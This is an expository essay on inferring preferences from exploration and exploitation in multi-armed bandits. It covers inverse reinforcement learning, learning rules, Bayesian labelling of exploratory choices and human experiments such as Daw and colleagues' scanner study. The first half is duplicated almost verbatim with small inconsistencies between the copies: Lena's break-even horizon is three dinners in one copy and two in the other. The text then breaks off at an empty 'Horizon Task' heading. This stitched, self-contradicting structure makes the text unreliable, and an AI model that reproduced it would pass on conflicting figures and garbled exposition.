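# Learning an agent's preferences from how it explores and exploits in bandit problems

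## What is the problem, and what can the observer see?

An agent that chooses repeatedly among options it does not yet know well may pick one for its immediate reward or to learn something useful for later choices. Inferring the agent's preferences means working backwards from its sequence of choices to what it values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) places the wider problem of learning preferences from choices in economics, cognitive science and applied machine learning. The bandit problem, a simple model of repeated choice under uncertainty, isolates the part of that problem that concerns agents who are still learning about their options.

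A diner eats at the same restaurant every Friday and has never entered the one next door. She may dislike the food it serves. She may expect a bad meal there, though she would love a good one. Or she may think it has a fair chance of being good but never go, because she picks whichever dinner looks best that evening and gives no weight to learning what the other restaurant is like.

Suppose three diners each have ten dinners to come, and a dinner at the usual restaurant is worth 6 to each of them. A single visit to the restaurant next door would show a diner how good it is.

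- Ruth knows the cuisine next door and rates it at 4. She has no reason to go.
- Omar would rate a good dinner there at 9 and a bad one at 2, but he gives the place a 5% chance of being good. A trial is worth 2.35 to him on the night, so it costs him 3.65 against his usual dinner. In return he gets a 5% chance of gaining 3 on each of the nine remaining evenings, or 1.35 in all. He stays away, and by his own beliefs he is right to.
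- Lena has Omar's tastes and puts the chance at 40%. A trial would cost her 1.2 on the night and bring an expected 10.8 afterwards. But she compares only tonight's 4.8 with tonight's 6, and stays where she is.

All three have the same record of ten dinners at the usual place. But Omar and Lena would enjoy a good dinner next door more than anything they eat now, while Ruth would be better off left alone.

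### The bandit problem

The diners face a small multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In each round, the agent pulls one of a fixed number of arms and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which the agent does not know in advance. The horizon, $T$, is the number of rounds the agent expects to play. Here the restaurants are the arms and the Fridays are the rounds.

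Psychologists use bandit problems in the laboratory. In *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers study how people play them and how individuals differ. Engineers use bandit algorithms to decide which configuration to test next. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) mention tuning large machine-learning systems and choosing battery charging protocols.

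An arm may be known (the agent knows its reward), untested (the agent has never pulled it) or partly tested (the agent has pulled it too few times to be sure of its reward). The diner's problem has one known arm and one untested arm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) calls a bandit with one known and one unknown arm a 1½-arm bandit.

Write $\mu_i$ for the mean reward of arm $i$ and $\mu^*$ for the mean of the best arm. The gap of arm $i$ is $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$. Regret is the reward that the agent loses, over all rounds, compared with always pulling the best arm:

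$$R_T = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[n_i],$$

where $n_i$ counts the pulls of arm $i$. An agent that pulls an arm with a gap of 0.3 twenty times loses 6 by it. A low-regret agent is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It cannot shrink as fast as one likes: every learning rule has at least logarithmic regret on some bandit.

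What the agent expects of an arm before pulling it is its prior belief. Each reward turns the prior into a posterior belief by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is simplest when beliefs and rewards are both Gaussian and the arms are unrelated. Let the agent start with an expectation $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ for an arm whose rewards have noise variance $s^2$. After $n$ pulls its posterior variance and mean are

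$$\sigma_n^2 = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{n}{s^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_n = \sigma_n^2\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\text{sum of rewards}}{s^2}\right).$$

Rewards affect the agent's posterior mean for each arm but not its posterior variance. An observer who knows the agent's prior variance and the noise can therefore count the pulls and calculate exactly how uncertain the agent is about each arm, without seeing any rewards. The observer still can't see what reward the agent expects from each arm. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) bases its method on this asymmetry.

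A choice is exploitative if the agent pulls the arm it currently believes has the highest expected immediate payoff, and exploratory if it pulls any other arm. Exploring lowers the expected payoff now but may raise later payoffs, by an amount that depends on the horizon. Lena's trial would make up for its expected loss with three dinners still to come, while Omar's would need twenty-six. Since both definitions depend on the agent's beliefs, an observer cannot tell exploratory choices from exploitative ones by looking at the choices alone.

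### Rules an agent may follow

A learning rule turns past pulls and rewards into the next choice. The following six rules differ a good deal in how much an observer can infer about the agent's preferences from its choices.

- A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the highest current estimate. Lena is one. If a good arm disappoints on its first pull, a greedy agent may never return to it.
- An epsilon-greedy agent does the same most of the time, but with a small probability (epsilon) it pulls an arm at random. Its exploration has no aim: it is as likely to re-test a hopeless arm as a promising one.
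- An upper confidence bound (UCB) agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. In a common version the bonus is $\sqrt{2\log T / n_i}$. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds that is about 1.86 after four pulls and 0.37 after a hundred, so a neglected arm sooner or later gets another turn.
- A Thompson sampling agent draws one plausible value for each arm from its posterior belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with exactly the probability that, by its own beliefs, the arm is the best one.
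- A Gittins index agent scores each arm by the sure payment per round that would be just as attractive as the right to go on pulling that arm for as long as it seems worthwhile. It pulls the arm with the highest score. When arms are independent and the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate over an endless horizon, this is the optimal policy, and so it serves as a model of a fully forward-looking agent.
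- A win-stay-lose-shift agent, in a bandit that pays 1 or 0, repeats its last pull after a 1 and moves to another arm at random after a 0. It keeps no estimates at all. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it spends a fixed share of its time on worse arms.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its usual assumption

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent should learn to act to collect reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from the agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

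Many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so optimal behaviour alone may not reveal which one an agent has. The problem is particularly bad in bandits, where an agent that already knows its best arm pulls that arm in every round. The observer learns that the other arms are worse but, as Guo and colleagues point out, not how much worse.

Nobody behaves quite optimally, so most work allows for mistakes, usually with the softmax rule. The agent chooses an action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha \, EU(a)}$, where $EU(a)$ is the action's expected utility and $\alpha$ sets how reliable the agent is. At $\alpha = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches perfect maximisation. Between two arms worth 6 and 5, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ picks the better one about 73% of the time, and an agent with $\alpha = 3$ about 95% of the time. Chan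 and colleagues use a simpler version for bandits, in which the agent knows what every arm pays and has a small probability of picking a worse one. In both models the agent is noisily optimal, meaning that it knows its best option and misses it only by random error.

This is a reasonable approximation for an agent with long experience of its options. The arm it pulls most often is very likely its favourite, so the observer can do little more than count pulls. The approximation can mislead when the agent's errors are not random. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives the example of a man who smokes every day while trying to quit. He acts against what he wants in the same way each time, so an observer whose model allows only for random errors will tend to conclude that he wants to smoke.

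Omar and Lena depart from the assumption in another way, because neither makes random errors. Omar acts sensibly on a pessimistic belief, and Lena considers only tonight. An observer who assumes they are noisily optimal will wrongly conclude that both dislike the restaurant next door. An assistant that makes the same mistake about a person who is still learning can keep choosing a worse arm indefinitely.

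### Watching during learning

In his 1998 paper *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, which brought inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers, Stuart Russell asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted by Guo and colleagues). Most later work assumed instead that the agent was already an expert and had finished learning.

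Russell's question is worth revisiting because when a learning agent gives up on an arm can reveal how bad that arm is. If two arms are nearly equal in value, a careful learner switches between them for a long time before settling on one. If one arm is terrible, the learner abandons it almost at once. An expert that already knew the values would choose the better arm every time in both cases, so its choices would not show how much better that arm is.

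In the inverse bandit problem, an observer sees which arm the agent pulls in each round, but not the rewards, and must estimate the arms' rewards. Chan and colleagues used the name in 2019 for the case where the agent is a person whose learning rule maps past pulls and rewards to the next pull. Three years later, Guo and colleagues treated it as a statistical estimation problem and measured success by the expected distance between the estimated and true mean reward of each arm. They distinguish this from the easier task of ranking the arms. Ordering the arms by how often a good learner pulled them usually ranks them correctly, but does not show whether the second-best arm is nearly as good as the best or half as good.

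The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the pulls in such a record are not repeated samples from one fixed distribution. This is the main technical difference from the noisily optimal case, where an observer can pool all the choices and count how often each was made. In an inverse bandit problem, the order of the choices matters. For example, ten pulls of an arm at the start followed by none are different evidence from ten pulls spread over a thousand rounds.

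### Two kinds of ignorance

"The agent is still learning" can mean two things. It helps to write the mean reward of an arm as a sum over the outcomes $o$ that the arm may produce:

$$\mu_i = \sum_o P(o \mid i)\, U(o).$$

$P(o \mid i)$ is the chance that arm $i$ produces outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome to the agent.

An agent may know its tastes but not what an arm delivers, so that it is certain about $U$ and uncertain about $P$. This is true of Omar and of the agents that Evans and colleagues study, which walk through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. In one example, the agent takes a roundabout path to a vegetarian café. One possible explanation is that it knew it wanted noodles and was heading for a noodle shop, but did not know that the shop was closed.

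Alternatively, the agent may know what an arm delivers but not whether it likes it. In that case, $P$ is known and $U$ is uncertain. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone rearranging a desk, who can see where everything will go but has to work there for a while to find out whether the arrangement suits them.

The two problems can be the same to the agent, since in both it pulls an arm, gets a reward and revises an estimate. The same bandit model could represent either one. But I think the distinction still matters to the observer.

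## What is the problem, and what can the observer see?

An agent that chooses repeatedly among options it does not yet know well may pick one for its immediate reward, for information that could help it choose later, or both. To infer the agent's preferences, an observer must work backwards from the sequence of choices to what the agent values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes the wider problem of learning preferences from choices as one found in economics, cognitive science and applied machine learning. The bandit problem, a simple model of repeated choice under uncertainty, isolates the part of that problem that concerns agents who are still learning about their options.

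A diner eats at the same restaurant every Friday and has never entered the one next door. She may dislike the food there. She may expect it to be bad, although she would love it if it turned out well. Or she may think it has a fair chance of being good but never go, because each Friday she picks the dinner that looks best for that evening and gives no weight to learning what the other restaurant is like.

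Suppose that a dinner at the usual place is worth 6 to each of three diners, that each has ten dinners left, and that a single visit to the restaurant next door is enough to learn how good it is.

- Ruth knows the cuisine next door and rates it at 4. She has no reason to go.
- Omar would rate a good dinner there at 9 and a bad one at 2, but he gives the place a 5% chance of being good. A trial is worth 2.35 to him on the night, so it costs him 3.65 against his usual dinner. In return he gets a 5% chance of gaining 3 on each of the nine remaining evenings, or 1.35 in all. He stays away, and by his own beliefs he is right to.
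- Lena has Omar's tastes and puts the chance at 40%. A trial would cost her 1.2 on the night and bring an expected 10.8 afterwards. But she compares only tonight's 4.8 with tonight's 6, and stays where she is.

All three leave the same record of ten dinners at the usual place. Omar and Lena would enjoy a good dinner next door more than their usual one, but Ruth would not.

### The bandit problem

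The diners face a small multi-armed bandit problem. In each round, the agent pulls one of a fixed number of arms and receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, which the agent does not know in advance. The horizon, $T$, is the number of rounds the agent expects to play. Here the restaurants are the arms and the Fridays are the rounds.

Psychologists use the task to study people. *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers) examines exploration, exploitation and the differences between individuals. Engineers use bandit algorithms to decide which configuration to test next. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of tuning large machine-learning systems and choosing charging protocols for batteries.

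An arm may be known (the agent knows what reward it gives), untested (the agent has never pulled it) or partly tested (the agent has pulled it too few times to be sure). Omar and Lena have one known arm and one untested one. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) calls a bandit with one known and one unknown arm a 1½-arm bandit.

Write $\mu_i$ for the mean reward of arm $i$ and $\mu^*$ for the mean of the best arm. The gap of arm $i$ is $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$. Regret is the reward that the agent loses, over all rounds, compared with always pulling the best arm. Its expected value is

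$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[n_i],$$

where $n_i$ counts the pulls of arm $i$. An agent that pulls an arm with a gap of 0.3 twenty times loses 6 by it. A low-regret agent is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. There is a limit to how well any agent can do: Chan and colleagues cite the classical result that every learning rule has at least logarithmic regret on some bandit.

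What the agent expects of an arm before pulling it is its prior belief. Each reward turns the prior into a posterior belief by Bayes' rule. The arithmetic is simplest when beliefs and rewards are both Gaussian and the arms are unrelated. Let the agent start with an expectation $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ for an arm whose rewards have noise variance $s^2$. After $n$ pulls its posterior variance and mean are

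$$\sigma_n^2 = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{n}{s^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m_n = \sigma_n^2\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\text{sum of rewards}}{s^2}\right).$$

The rewards affect the agent's posterior mean for each arm but not its posterior variance. An observer who knows the agent's prior variance and the noise can therefore count the pulls and calculate exactly how uncertain the agent is about each arm without seeing the rewards. The observer still cannot tell what reward the agent expects from each arm. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) bases its method on this difference.

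A choice is exploitative if the agent pulls the arm it currently believes has the highest expected immediate payoff, and exploratory if it pulls any other arm. Exploring lowers the expected immediate payoff but may raise later ones, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Lena's trial would break even with only two dinners to come, while Omar's would need twenty-six. Because both definitions depend on the agent's beliefs, an observer cannot tell from a choice alone which kind it is.

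### Rules an agent may follow

A learning rule turns past pulls and rewards into the next choice. These six come up again and again in the literature.

- A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the highest current estimate. Lena is one. If a good arm disappoints on its first pull, a greedy agent may never return to it.
- An epsilon-greedy agent does the same most of the time, but with a small probability (epsilon) it pulls an arm at random. Its exploration has no aim: it is as likely to re-test a hopeless arm as a promising one.
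- An upper confidence bound (UCB) agent adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. In a common version the bonus is $\sqrt{2\log T / n_i}$. With a horizon of 1,000 rounds that is about 1.86 after four pulls and 0.37 after a hundred, so an arm with few pulls keeps a large bonus while the others lose theirs.
- A Thompson sampling agent draws one plausible value for each arm from its posterior belief and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It therefore pulls each arm with exactly the probability that, by its own beliefs, the arm is the best one.
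- A Gittins index agent scores each arm by the sure payment per round that would be just as attractive as the right to go on pulling that arm for as long as it seems worthwhile. It pulls the arm with the highest score. When arms are independent and the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate over an endless horizon, this is the optimal policy, so it can stand for a fully forward-looking agent.
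- A win-stay-lose-shift agent, in a bandit that pays 1 or 0, repeats its last pull after a 1 and moves to another arm at random after a 0. It keeps no estimates at all. Its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it spends a fixed share of its time on worse arms.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its usual assumption

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

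Inferring an agent's preferences from optimal behaviour is difficult because many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The problem is particularly bad in bandits, where an agent that already knows its best arm pulls it in every round. The observer learns that the other arms are worse but, as Guo and colleagues point out, not by how much.

Nobody behaves quite optimally, so most work allows for mistakes. A common choice is the softmax rule, where the agent chooses an action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha \, EU(a)}$. Here $EU(a)$ is the action's expected utility and $\alpha$ sets how reliable the agent is. At $\alpha = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches perfect maximisation. Between two arms worth 6 and 5, an agent with $\alpha = 1$ picks the better one about 73% of the time, and an agent with $\alpha = 3$ about 95% of the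 time. Chan and colleagues use a simpler version for bandits, in which the agent knows every arm's reward and has a small probability of picking a worse arm. In both versions the agent is noisily optimal, meaning that it knows its best option and misses it only by random error.

This is a reasonable approximation for an agent with long experience of its options. The arm it pulls most often is very likely its favourite, so the observer needs to do little more than count pulls. The approximation is less reliable when the agent's errors are systematic. The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, gives the example of a man who smokes every day while trying to quit. Because he makes the same error each time, an observer who allows only for random noise may well conclude that he wants to smoke.

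Omar and Lena break the assumption without any slip at all. Omar acts sensibly on a pessimistic belief and Lena never looks past tonight, but an observer who takes them for noisily optimal will put both down as people who dislike the restaurant next door. (An assistant that makes this mistake about a person who is still learning can end up backing the wrong arm for good.)

### Watching during learning

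The idea of observing an agent while it is still learning goes back to the start of the field. Stuart Russell's 1998 paper *Learning agents for uncertain environments* introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI researchers. In it, he asked whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted in Guo et al.). Much of the later work assumed instead that the agent was already an expert.

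Russell's question is worth revisiting because, when a learner's rule responds to rewards, how soon it gives up on a bad arm depends on how bad that arm is. If two arms are nearly equal in worth, a careful learner switches between them for a long time before it settles. If one is terrible, the learner stops pulling it early. An expert that has finished learning would behave the same way in both cases.

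In the inverse bandit problem, the observer sees which arm the agent pulls in each round, but not the rewards, and must estimate each arm's mean reward. Chan and colleagues used the name in 2019 for a version in which the agent is a person whose learning rule maps past pulls and rewards to the next pull. In 2022, Guo and colleagues framed it as a statistical estimation problem and measured success by the expected distance between each arm's estimated and true mean reward. They distinguish this from the easier task of ranking the arms, which the observer can do by counting how often a good learner pulled each one. A ranking doesn't show whether the second-best arm is nearly as good as the best or half as good.

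The order of choices matters because a learner's choice distribution shifts as rewards come in. Ten pulls of an arm at the start and none afterwards are different evidence from ten pulls spread over a thousand rounds. A noisily optimal agent, by contrast, draws every choice from one fixed distribution, so an observer can just count the choices.

### Two kinds of ignorance

"The agent is still learning" can mean two things. It helps to write the mean reward of an arm as a sum over the outcomes $o$ that the arm may produce:

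$$\mu_i = \sum_o P(o \mid i)\, U(o).$$

$P(o \mid i)$ is the chance that arm $i$ produces outcome $o$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome to the agent.

An agent may know its tastes but not what an arm delivers, in which case $U$ is settled and $P$ is uncertain. Omar is like this, and so are the agents that Evans and colleagues study, who walk through a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. In one example the agent takes a roundabout path to a vegetarian café, possibly because it knew it liked noodles and headed for a noodle shop without knowing that the shop was closed.

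The agent may instead know what an arm delivers but not whether it will like the outcome, so $P$ is known and $U$ is uncertain. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone organising a desk, who can see where everything will go but has to try different arrangements to find out which one works.

The two problems can be the same for the agent, since in both it pulls an arm, gets a reward and revises an estimate. They differ for the observer, who can see whether a shop was closed as well as the agent can, but can't see how comfortable a desk feels to the person using it. The agent's early choices also mean different things in the two problems. Omar's first dinner already reflects his settled utilities, mixed with his beliefs, whereas the first arrangement of a desk reflects only a guess about a taste that the person has yet to discover.

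### Three things to infer

Suppose the restaurant next door is in fact good. Omar's utilities are 9 for a good dinner and 2 for a bad one. The arm's true mean reward is therefore 9, but his current estimate of it is 2.35. An observer might want to infer his utilities, the true mean, or his estimate, and papers that appear to address the same problem sometimes try to infer different quantities.

Evans and colleagues try to infer the agent's utility over outcomes. This is the most useful of the three targets for giving advice, because it still applies when Omar moves to a town with different restaurants. Guo and colleagues try to infer the true mean rewards, which makes most sense when the agent is an algorithm running an experiment. Someone who has only the log of which configurations the algorithm tried could then judge all of them without running the experiment again. Petriconi and colleagues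 try to infer the agent's current estimate of the rewards in each round. In their example, a friend at a casino spreads coins over the slot machines while the observer watches and tries to infer what the friend now believes about each machine.

Petriconi and colleagues argue that, without further information, all that an agent's actions can reveal about rewards is what the agent believes about them. This must be right for an arm the agent has barely tried, since Omar's choices depend on his estimate of 2.35 and not on the true value of 9. The restriction matters less for arms the agent keeps pulling, because its estimates approach the true values, so an observer who recovers the estimates also gets close to the true values. Guo and colleagues also give their observer some further information, namely the agent's exact learning rule.

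What is within reach depends on what the observer gets to see.

| The observer sees | Utility over outcomes | True mean reward of an arm | The agent's current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Only jointly with the agent's beliefs; several combinations may fit | Gaps between arms, if the observer knows the rule and the rule responds to rewards (Guo and colleagues) | Inequalities: under UCB, for example, the arm the agent pulls had the highest estimate plus bonus |
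| Actions, and what each pull yielded | Yes, by rebuilding the agent's beliefs and fitting utilities to its choices, if the choices vary enough | Yes, by averaging, for arms with many pulls | Yes, by replaying the agent's updates, if the observer knows its prior and its rule |
| Actions and choice probabilities | Not separately from beliefs | Only as well as the agent itself knows it | Gaps between estimates, while the agent still divides its pulls (Petriconi and colleagues) |

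In the middle row, "what each pull yielded" covers two cases. When the agent knows its tastes, the observer sees an outcome, such as a closed shop or a plate of noodles, and must infer its value to the agent. In the textbook in StampyAI's collection, for example, the observer sees the agent's situation, observations and actions, reconstructs what the agent believed at each step, and looks for utilities that would make the actions likely given those beliefs. When the agent is discovering its tastes, the reward is the experience itself, and an observer who could see that experience would have little left to infer about the arms the agent has tried.

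An observer can't see choice probabilities directly, because a single pull shows only which arm the agent chose, not how likely it was to choose another. Petriconi and colleagues address this by considering agents that update their beliefs only between batches of pulls. The probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so the observer can estimate them by counting how often the agent pulls each arm.

The rows are also less distinct than they look. Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for bandits, but an agent using it repeats a pull after a reward of 1 and switches arms after a reward of 0. An observer who knows this rule can therefore infer every reward but the last from the actions alone.

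### Why only differences can be recovered

If we add 100 to every number in Omar's case, the usual dinner is worth 106, a good one next door 109 and a bad one 102. He would still lose 3.65 by trying the place next door and gain 1.35, so he still stays away. The observer could not tell from any sequence of choices which set of numbers is true.

The same holds for most of the learning rules. A greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which one is highest. A UCB agent adds a bonus to each average, so the constant raises every total equally. Under softmax, the constant multiplies every action's weight by $e^{\alpha c}$, which cancels when the weights become probabilities. Guo and colleagues therefore give the observer the mean reward of the best arm, but not which arm it is. They add that one can drop this assumption and estimate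 only the gaps. An observer may then learn that Lena would gain 3 from a good dinner next door without learning whether she enjoys eating out at all.

Guo and colleagues say that the invariance holds for "any natural demonstrator", but this claim needs two qualifications. First, an agent with a prior belief behaves the same only if the constant is added to its expectations as well as to the rewards. If every restaurant became better by 100 and Omar still expected 2.35 next door, he would have even less reason to try it. Second, a win-stay-lose-shift agent reacts to whether its last reward was a 1 rather than comparing arms, so adding a constant to the rewards changes what it does.

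Under softmax, doubling every utility and halving $\alpha$ produces the same choices, so the observer cannot tell strong preferences in an erratic agent from weak preferences in a reliable one. UCB reveals more about the scale of the rewards because its bonus is in the same units, and an observer who knows the bonus can use it to measure the gaps between rewards.

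## How can an observer tell an exploratory choice from an exploitative one?

Suppose Omar walks into the restaurant next door one Friday. He expects 2.35 there, against 6 at his usual place, so his choice is exploratory. Nadia has the same tastes but gives the restaurant a 90% chance of being good. She expects 8.3 there, so she is exploiting when she walks in, though the observer records the same visit for both.

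To label a choice as exploratory or exploitative, the observer first has to reconstruct the agent's beliefs. In practice, the observer picks a model of how the agent forms expectations, runs it on the agent's history, and checks at each step whether the agent took the arm with the highest expected reward. If the model is wrong about the beliefs, some of the labels will be wrong too.

### Payoff, bonus and noise

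Much of the work on how people explore uses some version of one formula. The agent gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

$$V_i = m_i + \beta\, u_i + \eta_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the immediate payoff the agent expects from arm $i$, $u_i$ is its uncertainty about that arm, and $\eta_i$ is random noise. The weight $\beta$ is the expected payoff the agent will give up for one more unit of uncertainty, and it is negative for an agent that avoids uncertain arms. When $\beta = 0$, the agent is greedy if there is no noise and follows the softmax rule if the noise has a suitable distribution.

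Only $m_i$ determines whether a choice is labelled exploratory or exploitative. An agent can choose an arm with a lower $m_i$ because the bonus $\beta u_i$ raised that arm's score, which is directed exploration, or because the noise did, which is random exploration. Many organisms do both, according to a review by Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues.

In the noisily optimal model, noise is simply error, but *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that an agent can come close to optimal performance by randomising its choices in the right way. An exploratory choice need not have a purpose, though, because a finger that slips onto the wrong button also pulls an arm with a lower expected payoff.

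### A worked example

Two arms each give a reward of either 1 or 0. Arm A has given a 1 on three of its four pulls, and the agent has never pulled arm B. If the agent began by thinking every success rate equally likely (a uniform prior), its belief about A is now a Beta(4,2) distribution, where 4 is the number of successes plus one and 2 is the number of failures plus one. The mean is 4/6, or 0.67. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* calculates an option's value to participants in the same way, and uses the distribution's variance to measure uncertainty.

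The agent now pulls B. The observer considers three explanations and gives them equal weight.

- The agent is a Thompson sampler with a uniform prior on B. It picks B with the probability that B is better than A, which is 1/3. It expects only 0.5 from B, so the pick is exploratory.
- The agent is epsilon-greedy with the same prior and an epsilon of 0.1. It chooses at random a tenth of the time and lands on B in half of those cases, so it picks B with probability 0.05. This pick is exploratory too.
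- The agent is epsilon-greedy but expects 0.8 from B. It picks B with probability 0.95, and the pick is exploitative.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pick was exploitative is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.333 + 0.05 + 0.95} \approx 0.71.$$

So an observer who sees an agent leave a good arm for one it has never tried should, on these assumptions, bet that it was exploiting. The answer depends heavily on the starting weights. If the observer thinks only one agent in ten is so optimistic about B and splits the rest evenly, the probability drops to about 0.36. (The convention for epsilon matters a little as well. Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration*, use it for the whole chance of taking the worse of two arms, which would turn 0.71 into about 0.68.)

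Later choices help an observer tell these agents apart. Suppose B gives no reward on this first pull, and the optimist's prior was Beta(8,2), as firm as if it had seen seven successes and one failure. The optimist now expects 8/11, or 0.73, from B and still prefers it. The Thompson sampler chooses B again with probability 1/7, and the other epsilon-greedy agent does so with probability 0.05.

| Explanation | Weight after the first pick of B | If the agent picks B again after the failure | If it returns to A |
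|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, uniform prior | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Epsilon-greedy, uniform prior | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| Epsilon-greedy, expects 0.8 from B | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

If the agent returns to A, the observer has to lower the probability that the first pick of B was exploitative from 0.71 to 0.12. The observer would have learned much less from a success on B, because all three agents would then have had good reason to pull B again.

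The example also shows that an observer needs to know more than the average of the agent's prior. An optimist with a weaker prior, Beta(4,1), also starts at 0.8, but one failure lowers its estimate to 0.67, level with A.

With the uniform prior, separating the Thompson sampler from the epsilon-greedy agent takes longer. If B keeps failing and A's record doesn't change, the Thompson sampler's chance of trying B again falls from 1/3 to 1/7, then 1/14, 0.04 and 0.02, while the epsilon-greedy agent's chance stays at 0.05. An observer who sees many such sequences can tell whether an agent's exploration responds to evidence.

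### When the observer cannot see the rewards

If the observer sees four pulls of A followed by one of B but not the payoffs, they have to consider every history of rewards that could have led to those choices.

Suppose the observer knows that the agent is a Thompson sampler with uniform priors, and has no view of its own about A's success rate. Before considering the agent's choices, the observer treats every number of successes in the four pulls of A, from zero to four, as equally likely. The agent is more likely to stay with an arm that succeeds, so its four pulls of A in a row raise the probability of at least three successes from 40% to 75%. The agent then left A, which was more likely if A had done poorly, so the probability falls to 55%.

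If A succeeded more than twice, the pick of B was exploratory. There is a 20% chance that A succeeded at most once, in which case the agent expected more from B and was exploiting. There is a 25% chance that A succeeded exactly twice, in which case the agent expected the same from both arms. An observer who had seen A's three successes and one failure would have known that the pick was exploratory.

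With two possible rewards per pull, four pulls have 16 possible reward sequences and twenty pulls have over a million. The observer can merge the sequences that leave the agent with the same beliefs, which keeps the sum over sequences manageable for simple arms. If the agent's beliefs are Gaussian and the pull counts determine the uncertainty term, the observer is unsure only about the payoff term.

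The human experiments below don't face this problem. The experimenter sees every payoff, and often sets the payoffs in advance.

### Labelling people's choices with a fitted model

In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) had 14 people choose repeatedly among four slot machines while in a brain scanner. Each machine's average payoff drifted from trial to trial, so a person who stuck to one machine could miss changes in the others. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 said they sometimes tried machines to find out which was currently best and otherwise took the one they thought best.

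The researchers fitted three choice rules to the data: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with a bonus for uncertainty. In all three, the simulated person learned through a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of each payoff and its uncertainty. Softmax fitted much better than epsilon-greedy, which means that people who left the best machine tended to choose a decent alternative rather than a random one. Adding the bonus made no difference, because its best-fitting value was close to zero.

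Daw and colleagues then ran the softmax model on each person's choices and winnings. They called a choice exploitative if the person picked the machine with the highest estimated payoff, and exploratory otherwise. This gave 2,646 exploitative choices and 1,515 exploratory ones, or 36% of the total. Some of the choices labeled exploratory may have been deliberate tests, some may have been slips, and others may have been exploitative choices by people whose estimates differed from the model's.

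The brain scans give some independent support for the labels. The right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and part of the parietal cortex were more active during choices labelled exploratory. The researchers checked whether switching machines or slower responses could better explain this activity, and found that they could not. So the labels reflect a real difference between choices, though that difference may not be that people were seeking information.

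The missing bonus is harder to interpret, because in ordinary bandit play payoff and uncertainty are tangled together. People mostly pull the arms they think are best, so those are the arms they know best. Write $\Delta m$ and $\Delta u$ for the differences between two arms in expected payoff and uncertainty, and take an extreme case in which $\Delta u$ is always exactly $-\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta m$. Under softmax with a bonus, the choice depends on

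$$\alpha(\Delta m + \beta\,\Delta u) = \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\right)\Delta m.$$

An agent with $\alpha = 1$ and no bonus then behaves exactly like an agent with $\alpha = 2$ and a bonus weight of 1, so no amount of data of this kind could distinguish them. Real data are less perfectly aligned, but the estimate of the bonus becomes less certain as they get closer to this case.

A later experiment with a similar task did find a bonus. *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* tested 31 men on four drifting arms, once on a placebo and once on each of two drugs. The best model had terms for directed exploration (the bonus), random exploration and perseveration, which is the tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward. The results may differ because perseveration keeps people on familiar arms while a bonus draws them away,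 so the two effects could roughly cancel in a model without a perseveration term. L-dopa, a dopamine precursor and one of the two drugs, reduced directed exploration.

### The Horizon Task

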